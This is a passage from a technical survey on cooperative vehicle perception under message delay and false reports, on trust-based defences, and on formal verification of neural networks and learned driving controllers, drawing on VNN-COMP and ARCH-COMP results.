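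TraF-Align and EgoRefine handle delay better because they predict where objects have moved since the sender's measurement. TraF-Align relies on the sender's past data, while EgoRefine also uses the receiver's current view as a reference. On a second data set, DAIR-V2X-Seq, in which roadside sensors at real junctions share data with a car, no method performed worse than a car using only its own sensors at any delay up to 400 milliseconds. Whether using old data is worse than using no shared data therefore depends on the setting as well as the method.

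Kong and colleagues trained EgoRefine on random delays between 0 and 400 milliseconds and tested it within the same range. A proof that no message is older than 400 milliseconds would show that the network only receives messages with delays in that range, but it would not guarantee any particular accuracy. Real links are also less regular than these tests. *CoInfra* (2025) points out that most evaluations of cooperative perception use simulation or ideal timing, whereas real deployments have random delays and missing messages.

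Yazgan and colleagues tested irregular delays on DAIR-V2X, a related set of real roadside recordings. Their method first shifts the sender's old feature grid to account for the sender's movement, then uses a network to make limited corrections. At an average delay of 500 milliseconds, the accuracy of LRCP, an existing method, dropped from 66.9 to 61.1, while theirs dropped from 66.4 to 63.5. At 300 milliseconds, the shift alone scored 62.2, the full method 64.0, and a perfect correction would have scored 66.0. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the shift, a calculated step that an engineer can analyse. The shift requires the sender's current position, which the benchmark supplies even when the features are late.

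Missing data did less damage than old data in these tests. When Yazgan and colleagues deleted blocks of the sender's features without any delay, LRCP's score dropped only from 66.9 to 65.5. They describe this as a stress test, not a model of a real radio channel. Position errors did more damage than additional delay. At a delay of 300 milliseconds, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees lowered their own method's score from 64.0 to 58.9, whereas increasing the delay to 500 milliseconds lowered it only to 63.5. They state that their limit on corrections has architectural and empirical support but is not a mathematical guarantee.

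VeriFuse rejects data older than 300 milliseconds and then relies on the vehicle's own sensors, which score 61.2 at the 0.5 threshold. With data exactly 300 milliseconds old, the full system scored 62.2, but a faster variant scored 59.8, below the score from the vehicle's sensors alone. At 500 milliseconds, with the old data rejected, the faster variant returned to 61.2. The 300-millisecond limit was too high for that variant, so an age limit has to be based on tests of the component that will use the data.

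### How delay changes driving

A lower detection score does not always lead to worse driving, since the missed car may be distant or driving away. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, tested complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator, with roadside units that shared their sensor data. In some runs they delayed the data by 0.5 to 1 second. In others they misreported the sender's position by up to 0.6 metres along each axis and its direction by up to 0.6 degrees. A 0.6-degree error shifts the reported position of an object 50 metres away by another half metre. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

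| System | Undisturbed | Delay | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| F-Cooper (intermediate fusion) | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| V2X-ViT (intermediate fusion) | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |
| Late fusion | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Own sensors only | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

V2X-ViT was the best system with undisturbed messages and the worst with delayed ones. It performed well despite position errors, which made early fusion and F-Cooper perform worse than the single car. A system's performance under one kind of disturbance is therefore a poor guide to its performance under the other.

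The sample is small. The published percentages are consistent with 19 routes, which would mean that V2X-ViT crashed on three more routes under delay, as its collision rate rose from 26.3% to 42.1%. Across the four cooperative systems, the average collision rate rose by 7.9 percentage points under each disturbance.

### Failures with valid messages

**A genuine sender can report something false.** The cause may be a broken sensor, a mistake by the sender's detector, or an attacker who controls a vehicle with a valid key. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how such faults affect six warning and advice functions, including one that warns a driver who is about to run a red light. In a typical test, the traffic light turns red but its messages still show green. The messages are on time and in the right format, and every number is within range.

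Wu and colleagues ran two copies of the car through the same scene to find out whether a message fault caused a crash or a red-light violation. One copy acted on the messages and the other on the true state of the simulation. They counted a failure only if the first copy failed and the second did not. At first, 7 of 50 scenarios produced such a failure. An automatic search that adjusted details such as the timing of the fault raised the total to 30, and a language model that rewrote the test descriptions added two more.

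Most missing, late or outdated messages caused no failure in the first round, because the functions detected the age of the data or tolerated it. Each function has an age limit, from 0.3 seconds for a car braking ahead to 1 second for traffic lights. At ten messages a second with 10 milliseconds of delay, three lost messages in a row exceed the 0.3-second limit. Wrong messages that looked fresh were more likely to change the car's behaviour. A message with a false timestamp can also pass the age check, because the receiver calculates the age from that timestamp.

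These functions are hand-written rules, and much of the search ran on a simplified simulator. A neural network has no explicit limit on message age unless its designers add one, so it could handle old messages worse than these rules do.

Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when a car has no radio. A lead car braked hard, out of sight and radio range of the third car in line. When the middle car passed the warning on, none of ten runs ended in a collision. When the middle car had no radio, nine did. In those nine runs, the third car could not tell that a warning was missing, because it had no reason to expect one. A network's input can be identical whether there is no car or there is a car that nobody reported.

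**Fusion software can combine correct data from different times as if they were simultaneous.** Suppose a car's own lidar measures another vehicle now, while a partner's report of the same vehicle is 0.1 seconds old. If that vehicle is moving at 30 m/s, the two positions are 3 metres apart. Software that ignores the time difference may place the vehicle between them or report two vehicles. The age check does not catch this error because both measurements satisfy the age bound, so the software must also estimate both positions at a common time before combining them.

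Even when vehicles measure at the same time, a car's list of tracked objects can still be wrong. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, simulated a highway on which all vehicles measured at the same instant and shared their lists. When half the vehicles had radios, a car knew about more than 97% of the vehicles within 300 metres. But its list also included objects that did not exist, known as ghosts, even when the shared data were accurate.

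The ghosts came from the rule for matching tracks. The software never merges two tracks from the same source because it assumes they are different objects. If one sender transmits two nearby tracks and the receiver merges one of them with its own track, the other can remain as a ghost. With larger satellite positioning errors, the share of real vehicles found fell by only about 2%, but the number of ghosts clearly increased. This fusion software is hand-written, so formal methods could in principle find the fault before any simulation does.

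**The network makes errors on correct data.** Guo and colleagues kept only routes that their driving software completed without a violation when it had perfect perception. The cooperative systems still crashed on 26.3% to 31.6% of those routes when messages were undisturbed. Delay and position error cannot explain these crashes, and a better radio protocol would not prevent them.

### Checking senders against each other

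A signature cannot show that a report is true, but a receiver can compare the report with what others observe. Liu, Luo and colleagues explain in *Waving the Double-Edged Sword* that this is necessary because a vehicle that trusts every report may brake hard for a pedestrian who does not exist, and a compromised roadside unit can mislead many vehicles at once.

The simplest way to compare reports is a majority vote. If at most f of the senders are dishonest, at least 2f + 1 vehicles must see the same place for the honest ones to outvote them. Three observers can therefore overrule one false report, but when only two observers disagree, the receiver can't tell which report is false. The vote also requires honest vehicles to agree, and vehicles that use the same detector may all miss the same object.

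*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) examines disagreement between honest vehicles, which can perceive the same object differently because they see it from different sides. A defence that treats disagreement as evidence of dishonesty may exclude an honest vehicle, along with objects that only this vehicle could see. An attacker can provoke such an exclusion. Making the defence more sensitive catches subtler false data but also makes wrongful exclusions more likely. The paper proposes that each vehicle mark doubtful regions of its own perception as uncertain.

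Many defences instead build up a trust score for each sender over time. A simple score is

(agreements + 1) / (agreements + disagreements + 2).

Suppose a sender reports 20 objects in each message and always lies about the same one. After ten messages it has 190 agreements and 10 disagreements, which gives it a score of 0.95 and hides the false reports. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SABER, a system that scores selected claims separately and checks them against other vehicles' evidence. In the example, a separate score for the false object would be 1/12, or about 0.08.

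On OPV2V, a simulated data set, SABER separated honest from dishonest senders better than MATE, an earlier trust method. It scored up to 0.43 higher with shared detections and up to 0.34 higher with shared features, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SABER also depends on another vehicle having evidence about the disputed object, but a report is most valuable when no other vehicle can see the object.

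Other defences judge received data against the receiver's own perception. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) objects that this perception may itself be wrong, and proposes comparing the combined results of consecutive frames instead, because a real scene changes little from one frame to the next. Any check of this kind has difficulty with slow changes. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) shows that false data can differ only slightly from the truth in each frame and still lead to unsafe driving, and argues that earlier evaluations of defences missed this.

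Even when the sender is genuine, none of these checks can establish that its report is true without an assumption about the other observers. A receiver that uses late fusion can limit the damage from false reports by letting messages add obstacles to its list but never remove one that its own sensors detected. A false report can then cause needless braking, but it cannot hide a car that the receiver has already detected. With intermediate fusion, the receiver combines the senders' features before it has a list of objects, so this rule requires a separate detector that uses only the receiver's sensors.

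## Proving properties of a neural network by itself

Checks on the message layer can limit a neural network's inputs, for example to numbers within stated ranges. To extend a guarantee to the network's output, an engineer has to prove a property of that output for every allowed input. Tools can do this automatically because a trained network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, even if nobody can read its purpose from the weights.

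### The query

A verification query consists of a network N, a set X of inputs and a condition P on the output. The property holds if N(x) satisfies P for every x in X. A tool can prove that the property holds, return a counterexample, or run out of time. The tool is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or returns a counterexample.

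Tools usually look for a counterexample first. They start from an input in X and repeatedly adjust it to bring the output closer to violating P. This is quick, but a failed search does not prove that P holds, because X contains too many inputs to try them all.

The networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the ReLUs, the network would be one linear formula and easy to check.

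### Three bounds for one small network

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a lowest and a highest value through each step. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₂. For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2, but h₁ = 2 needs x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 needs x₂ = −1.

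Linear relaxation keeps it by bounding each neuron with a formula in the inputs. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line

u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this line is z/2 + 1. So h₁ is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, and h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding the two cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, which is tighter but still above 2.5.

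Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(z), but the choice of α affects how tight the bound on y is. Setting α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while α = 0 gives the exact lower bound of 0. Tools search for good slopes automatically. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the α in α,β-CROWN, currently the strongest tool, refers to this search.

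Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. The natural place to split is where a ReLU switches between zero and its input.

| Case | Output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | h₂ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

In the first case h₁ is zero, so the interval bound on h₂ is enough without also splitting h₂. Together the cases prove y ≤ 2, which meets the requirement. The bound is exact, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2. If the requirement had been y ≤ 1.5, the same input would be a counterexample.

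A tool can also split the inputs rather than the neurons. Halving the range of x₂ lowers the relaxation bound from 3 to about 2.67, and further cuts lower it more. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but an image has thousands, and halving the range of each one just once would produce too many pieces to check.

### Why the worst case is NP-complete

A network with n ReLUs that could each be active or inactive has up to 2ⁿ cases. Branch and bound usually visits only a few of them, but there is strong reason to think that no method can always avoid exponential growth. For ReLU networks and linear conditions, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time.

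A solution is easy to check because knowing which ReLUs are on leaves only a linear problem, which standard methods solve quickly.

To show that the problem is as hard as any other of this kind, one can turn a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make all of them true at once. Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, the neuron

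ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 for the other seven combinations. An output y₁, equal to 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

The inputs could still take non-Boolean values such as 0.5. To rule these out, a second output y₂ sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over every variable x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 then exists exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a tool that answered every query quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

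Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester uses an encoding of this type to test verification tools, because he can generate formulas whose answers he already knows. His set has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100. NP-completeness limits what a tool can guarantee for every network, but many networks are much easier to verify than the worst case.

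### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero.

Seven tools competed in 2025, on 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 instances in the regular track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on the same approach, which combines linear bounds computed on a graphics processor with branch and bound.

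The July 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,373 instances in the regular track. α,β-CROWN won again.

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

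SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation once, without splitting into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the difference is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but most of the proofs still seem to need more than one pass of linear relaxation.

The winner's 94% is not an estimate of how often verification would succeed on a carmaker's networks. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 91% of the rest. The instances are also not a random sample, since participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track and some proposers remove easy instances to make their benchmark harder.

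### Wrong answers and rounding

A verification tool is software and can have bugs, even though a mathematical proof cannot be wrong about its model. In 2026, Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers, 86 concerned the sentence classifiers. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with an AI coding assistant, finished second without a recorded error.

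These totals mix two kinds of mistake. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, whereas a false proof could put an unsafe network in a car. False proofs are also harder to detect, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team therefore contributed a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Its own tool gave one wrong answer on that benchmark, its only one in the regular track. A better safeguard, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal, is to require each tool to output a proof that separate software can check.

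Other contradictions come from rounding. Most verification algorithms treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer usually runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only about seven digits for 32-bit numbers. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. For example, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0 because rounding drops the 1, while subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1.

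Different processors add in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on each. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, first counting only counterexamples that worked exactly on their own machine, then also accepting those within a tolerance of one millionth.

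| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The numbers rise because each additional counterexample can contradict another tool's claimed proof. SobolBox is a special case because it samples inputs, and its developer states that its positive answers are not sound. α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers under either rule.

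The 2026 rules no longer allow tolerance on the input. If a counterexample breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. A new benchmark on adaptive cruise control, where a car regulates its speed to follow another, seems to contain such a case. For its 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one instance must therefore have both a reported proof and a reported counterexample, yet none of the three tools received a penalty.

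Such conflicts matter only when the output can come close to the required limit. In the small network above, the requirement y ≤ 2.5 leaves a margin of 0.5 over the exact maximum, far more than rounding could add in three additions, while y ≤ 2 leaves no margin. For a large network, an engineer has to bound the rounding error through every layer and show that the margin is larger. One way is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up during the proof. PyRAT's developers claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic for its version on ordinary processors, but not for graphics processors.

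The proof must also apply to the network that runs in the car. If a carmaker compresses the weights to 8-bit integers to fit the vehicle's chip, the compressed network computes a different function, and the original proof does not cover it without a bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ.

### How far the vision benchmarks are from a car's camera

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks involve images, and some involve object detectors or transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many vision systems. These are α,β-CROWN's results in 2026:

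| Benchmark | Network and input | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 input values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLO, object detector | Reduced network, 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB, based on YOLO | 100,000 parameters, 2 varying inputs | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | About 70,000 parameters, 32 × 32 pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
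| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters, 32 × 56 pixels | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million parameters, 1.2 million input values | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The largest network in the table has proofs for all its instances, so parameter count alone does not determine whether verification succeeds. The size of the input set matters as much. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel vary, so most neurons stay either active or inactive across the whole input set. In the Collins Aerospace benchmark, the only one with an input as large as a camera image, every property turned out to be false.

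The YOLO benchmark is the closest to a car's detector, but it differs greatly from one. It uses a version of YOLOv2, an object detector, with the main part replaced by a much smaller network. Its images have 2,704 pixels, while a full-HD camera image has about 770 times as many. The property to be proved is also weak. It requires only that, after small changes to the image, at least one of the detector's 845 candidate boxes still reports the original object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy this while putting the object in the wrong place or reporting several false objects. The property does not cover the distance to the car ahead, which the brake controller in the gap example needs.

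The transformers in the benchmark had to be shrunk to two or three layers, and one of their standard operations had to be replaced with another that is easier to verify. These classifiers get only about 60% of ordinary test images right. A driving model with a billion parameters would be about 14,000 times larger than they are.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "holds" would probably also score 200. ACT also gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks.

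The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for driving. The three networks use weights limited mostly to +1 and −1, which makes them small enough for cheap hardware. The best of them recognises 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. In the 45 verification instances, every pixel value can change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. No tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, so high test accuracy evidently does not mean that a network is stable under small changes.

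MetaRoom uses a more physical kind of change, a slight movement of the camera. In 93 of 100 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that the network still gives the right answer. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 30 metres per second covers that distance in a third of a microsecond.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Larger and faster tools would not remove the missing specification, which already stood in the way of a proof about the gap estimate. For a pedestrian detector, the property an engineer wants is

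for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network reports a pedestrian.

Proving that a neural network detects pedestrians correctly requires a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images containing a pedestrian, including those of people in raincoats, behind prams or half hidden by parked cars. If someone had such a formula, the car could use it as the detector instead of a neural network.

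Tools therefore prove a substitute, local robustness, which means that the answer stays the same for every input close to one given input. For an image x₀ that the network assigns to class c, and a small number ε, the property is:

for every image x whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, the network also answers c.

This specification is complete without a definition of a pedestrian. In the transformer benchmark, each of 3,072 colour values may go up or down by one level, which allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different images that all look the same to a person. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel usually produces an image outside this set, because pixels at the edge of a white lane marking can change by more than 100 levels.

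Local robustness also does not guarantee that the network's answer is correct. A network that reports an empty road for every image is robust for any ε. A less extreme network might mistake children in costumes for traffic cones and still be provably robust to small changes in brightness.

The usual reply is to count only images with a correct label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool also proves robustness. A network that always reports an empty road would then fail on every test image with a pedestrian. Developers can raise this number by training the network to make proofs easier, but that reduces ordinary accuracy. The 2026 competition included networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

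| Network | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 levels of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2 levels of 255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 levels of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The wider network makes fewer mistakes but has a lower certified accuracy, and the timeouts could account for the difference. α,β-CROWN left one in seven images undecided, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

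Certified accuracy is useful, but it combines proofs with sampling. Each proof covers only inputs close to one labelled photograph. Predicting how the network will behave on new photographs is a statistical problem, which conformal methods address by deriving error bounds from test data.

Another approach uses a second network to generate the input images instead of specifying them by their pixels. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The network under test estimates the distance from the picture. Like the gap requirement, the property relates two distances, since the estimate must stay within a small range of the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 instances and found counterexamples for 12. These proofs apply only to pictures that the generator can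 produce, so an engineer would still have to show that the generator covers what a real camera records.

### Networks whose inputs are physical quantities

The specification problem arises only in perception. If a network's inputs are distances, speeds and angles, an engineer can write down what it must do. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. An engineer can write a rule such as "if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, do not advise keeping course" as a range for each input and a comparison between outputs.

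Researchers wrote ten such properties for ACAS Xu, and VNN-COMP checks them in 186 combinations of network and property. Early attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per combination, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. The property holds in 139 combinations. In the other 47, the network breaks it for at least one input, which test flights could easily have missed. Commercial software also supports the method, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows users how to check the whole set.

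A connected car has networks of this type wherever a learned decision component receives numbers instead of images. Suppose a network uses the speeds of two cars and the reported gap between them to decide when to brake. In the gap example, two cars at 30 m/s needed 35.75 metres between them, so an engineer could require the network to command braking whenever both cars drive at that speed and the true gap is smaller.

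The network receives only the reported gap, and the guarantee on message age helps bound the error in that gap. With messages at most 0.1 seconds old, and with the position, speed and clock errors assumed earlier, the reported gap could be wrong by up to 0.86 metres. The query must therefore cover every reported gap up to 36.61 metres. If a tool proves it, the network brakes at every true gap below 35.75 metres, provided the errors stay within those limits. Current tools can easily produce such a proof for a network with three inputs.

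The same argument works for the object lists used in late fusion, although the set of inputs grows with every object. It does not work for shared feature grids or camera images, where the specification problem arises again.

Even with physical inputs, the proof covers a single decision and not the closed loop, in which each decision changes the network's next inputs.

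## Proving properties of a vehicle steered by a learned controller

A network can meet its requirement on every decision and still cause a crash, so a proof about driving must cover the network and the motion of the cars together. The usual method is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can enter from given starting states within a given time.

### One control period at a time

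A computer cannot evaluate a network at every instant. The usual arrangement, which *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes, is to evaluate it at fixed moments and hold the output constant in between. The time from one evaluation to the next is the control period. For each period, a reachability tool goes through the same steps:

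1. Take the set of states the cars could be in at the start of the period.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, for example by linear relaxation.
3. Advance the equations of motion to the end of the period, for every state in the set and every output within the bounds. Record the states in between as well, since two cars could touch between samples.
4. Compare the recorded states with the requirement, then use the final set as the next starting set.

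The computed set contains every state the vehicle can reach and usually some it cannot. If the set contains no forbidden states, the property holds. If it contains one, the result is unknown until someone finds a real run that violates the property.

A small example shows how quickly the impossible states can take over. Let x be the number of metres by which a follower's gap exceeds the desired gap. Once a second, a network with two neurons sets the speed at which the follower closes in during the next second:

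u = ½ ReLU(x) − ½ ReLU(−x).

This is x/2. Each second the deviation goes from x to x − u, so it halves, and a deviation of 1 metre shrinks to about a millimetre in ten seconds.

Suppose a tool stores only ranges. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −½ and ½, and both ranges are exact. But the tool computes that x − u lies between −1.5 and 1.5, because it allows for x = 1 together with u = −½, a combination that never occurs. The range grows by half every second and reaches ±57.7 metres after ten seconds. Halving the starting range delays this growth by less than two seconds.

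Practical tools avoid most of the problem by storing the state as a formula in terms of the starting values. After one second, the formula is x₀ − x₀/2 = x₀/2, which is exact. Real networks and car dynamics are nonlinear, so tools approximate them with polynomials and add a small range to cover the approximation error. These ranges still accumulate from one period to the next.

### The cruise control benchmark

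ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of reachability tools, has a category for systems under neural control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, one of which is a car following another. The following car's controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the leader and the difference in speed, and outputs an acceleration command.

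At the start, the follower drives at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the leader at 32 to 32.2 m/s, between 79 and 100 metres ahead. The leader then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². For the next 5 seconds, the distance must never fall below

10 m + 1.4 s × the follower's speed,

which is about 52 metres at the starting speed. The model tracks position, speed and acceleration for both cars and includes air drag and a lag between a command and its effect.

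| Tool | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Holds | 3.18 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Holds | 2.92 s |
| JuliaReach | Holds | 0.49 s |
| immrax | Holds, for a controller that acts continuously | 0.12 s |

All four ran on the same server, although Sasaki and colleagues caution that the programming language affects the running times. CROWN-Reach combines a method for the equations of motion with α,β-CROWN, which won the competition for verifying neural networks on their own.

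The property is easier to satisfy than it sounds. By the benchmark's equations, a follower that held 30.2 m/s while the leader braked would still be about 67 metres behind after 5 seconds, and would break the requirement only after 6 to 7 seconds. Within the 5 seconds, the network could violate it only by speeding up behind a braking car. The proof rules out a violation for every starting state in the given ranges, but it does not show that the network brakes well.

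It also covers only one manoeuvre. The leader brakes at once, gently and in a prescribed way, whereas in the gap example it could brake at any moment and at any rate up to 8 m/s². A tool can handle a leader that behaves less predictably by treating the leader's command as a range of values, which makes the computed set larger.

The benchmark also gives the network exact distances and speeds. An engineer could include message errors in the second step by bounding the network's output over a wider set of inputs. With messages 0.1 seconds old and the errors assumed earlier, each distance would become a range of ±0.86 metres. Widening the input set is the most direct way to connect a proof about the message layer to one about the closed loop.

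### Where the tools reach their limits

Cruise control is one of the easier cases. On others, the tools differ widely:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified |
| Same robot, training on sets of states | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
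| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result listed | Unknown |

CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour for the quadrotor because it split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each direction. In the docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to its safety requirement, a nonlinear limit on speed that depends on distance.

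The robot rows suggest that developers can make a controller easier to verify by training it on sets of states, which accounts for uncertainty, rather than on individual states. CORA verified the network trained on sets about 180 times faster than a network of the same size trained on individual states for the same task.

Sasaki and colleagues describe the benchmark networks as fairly simple. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, although tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation. The returning tools produced essentially the same verdicts as in 2025. The main change was in speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14.

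Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, shows why the loop matters even for tiny networks. It consists of nine networks with three inputs each, which advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The starting climb rate and how hard the pilot responds affect whether the two aircraft come too close within ten seconds. With an intermediate response, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved two of the four starting rates safe and found violations for the other two. When the pilot always chose the response that brought the aircraft closer together, only one starting rate remained safe. A safety proof for a car that warns the driver but leaves the braking to them also needs a model of the driver.

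### The same network on a different schedule

The three tools other than immrax assume that the controller samples its inputs periodically. immrax cannot model periodic sampling, so it assumes that the controller's output changes continuously with the state. The two assumptions led to the same verdict for cruise control but to different verdicts for the single pendulum.

The pendulum starts at an angle of 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, and its network sets a torque every 0.05 seconds. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does. When the network instead adjusted the torque continuously, immrax found a run in which the angle was still outside this range at 0.5 seconds. The network, pendulum and requirement were the same in both cases, so the different result came from the timing of the torque updates.

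The periodic controller works better than continuous feedback here, probably because it holds a torque computed from a slightly older state, when the pendulum was moving outwards faster or returning more slowly, and so pushes it back harder. A developer can't assume that more frequent updates preserve a proof.

The attitude control benchmark, in which a network turns a rigid body, may be a second example. The 2026 report is inconsistent on this benchmark, because its results table lists immrax's verdict as a violation while its text reports a successful verification. The abstract of the previous edition, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), lists both benchmarks as cases where immrax's different assumption changed the result, which is consistent with the table.

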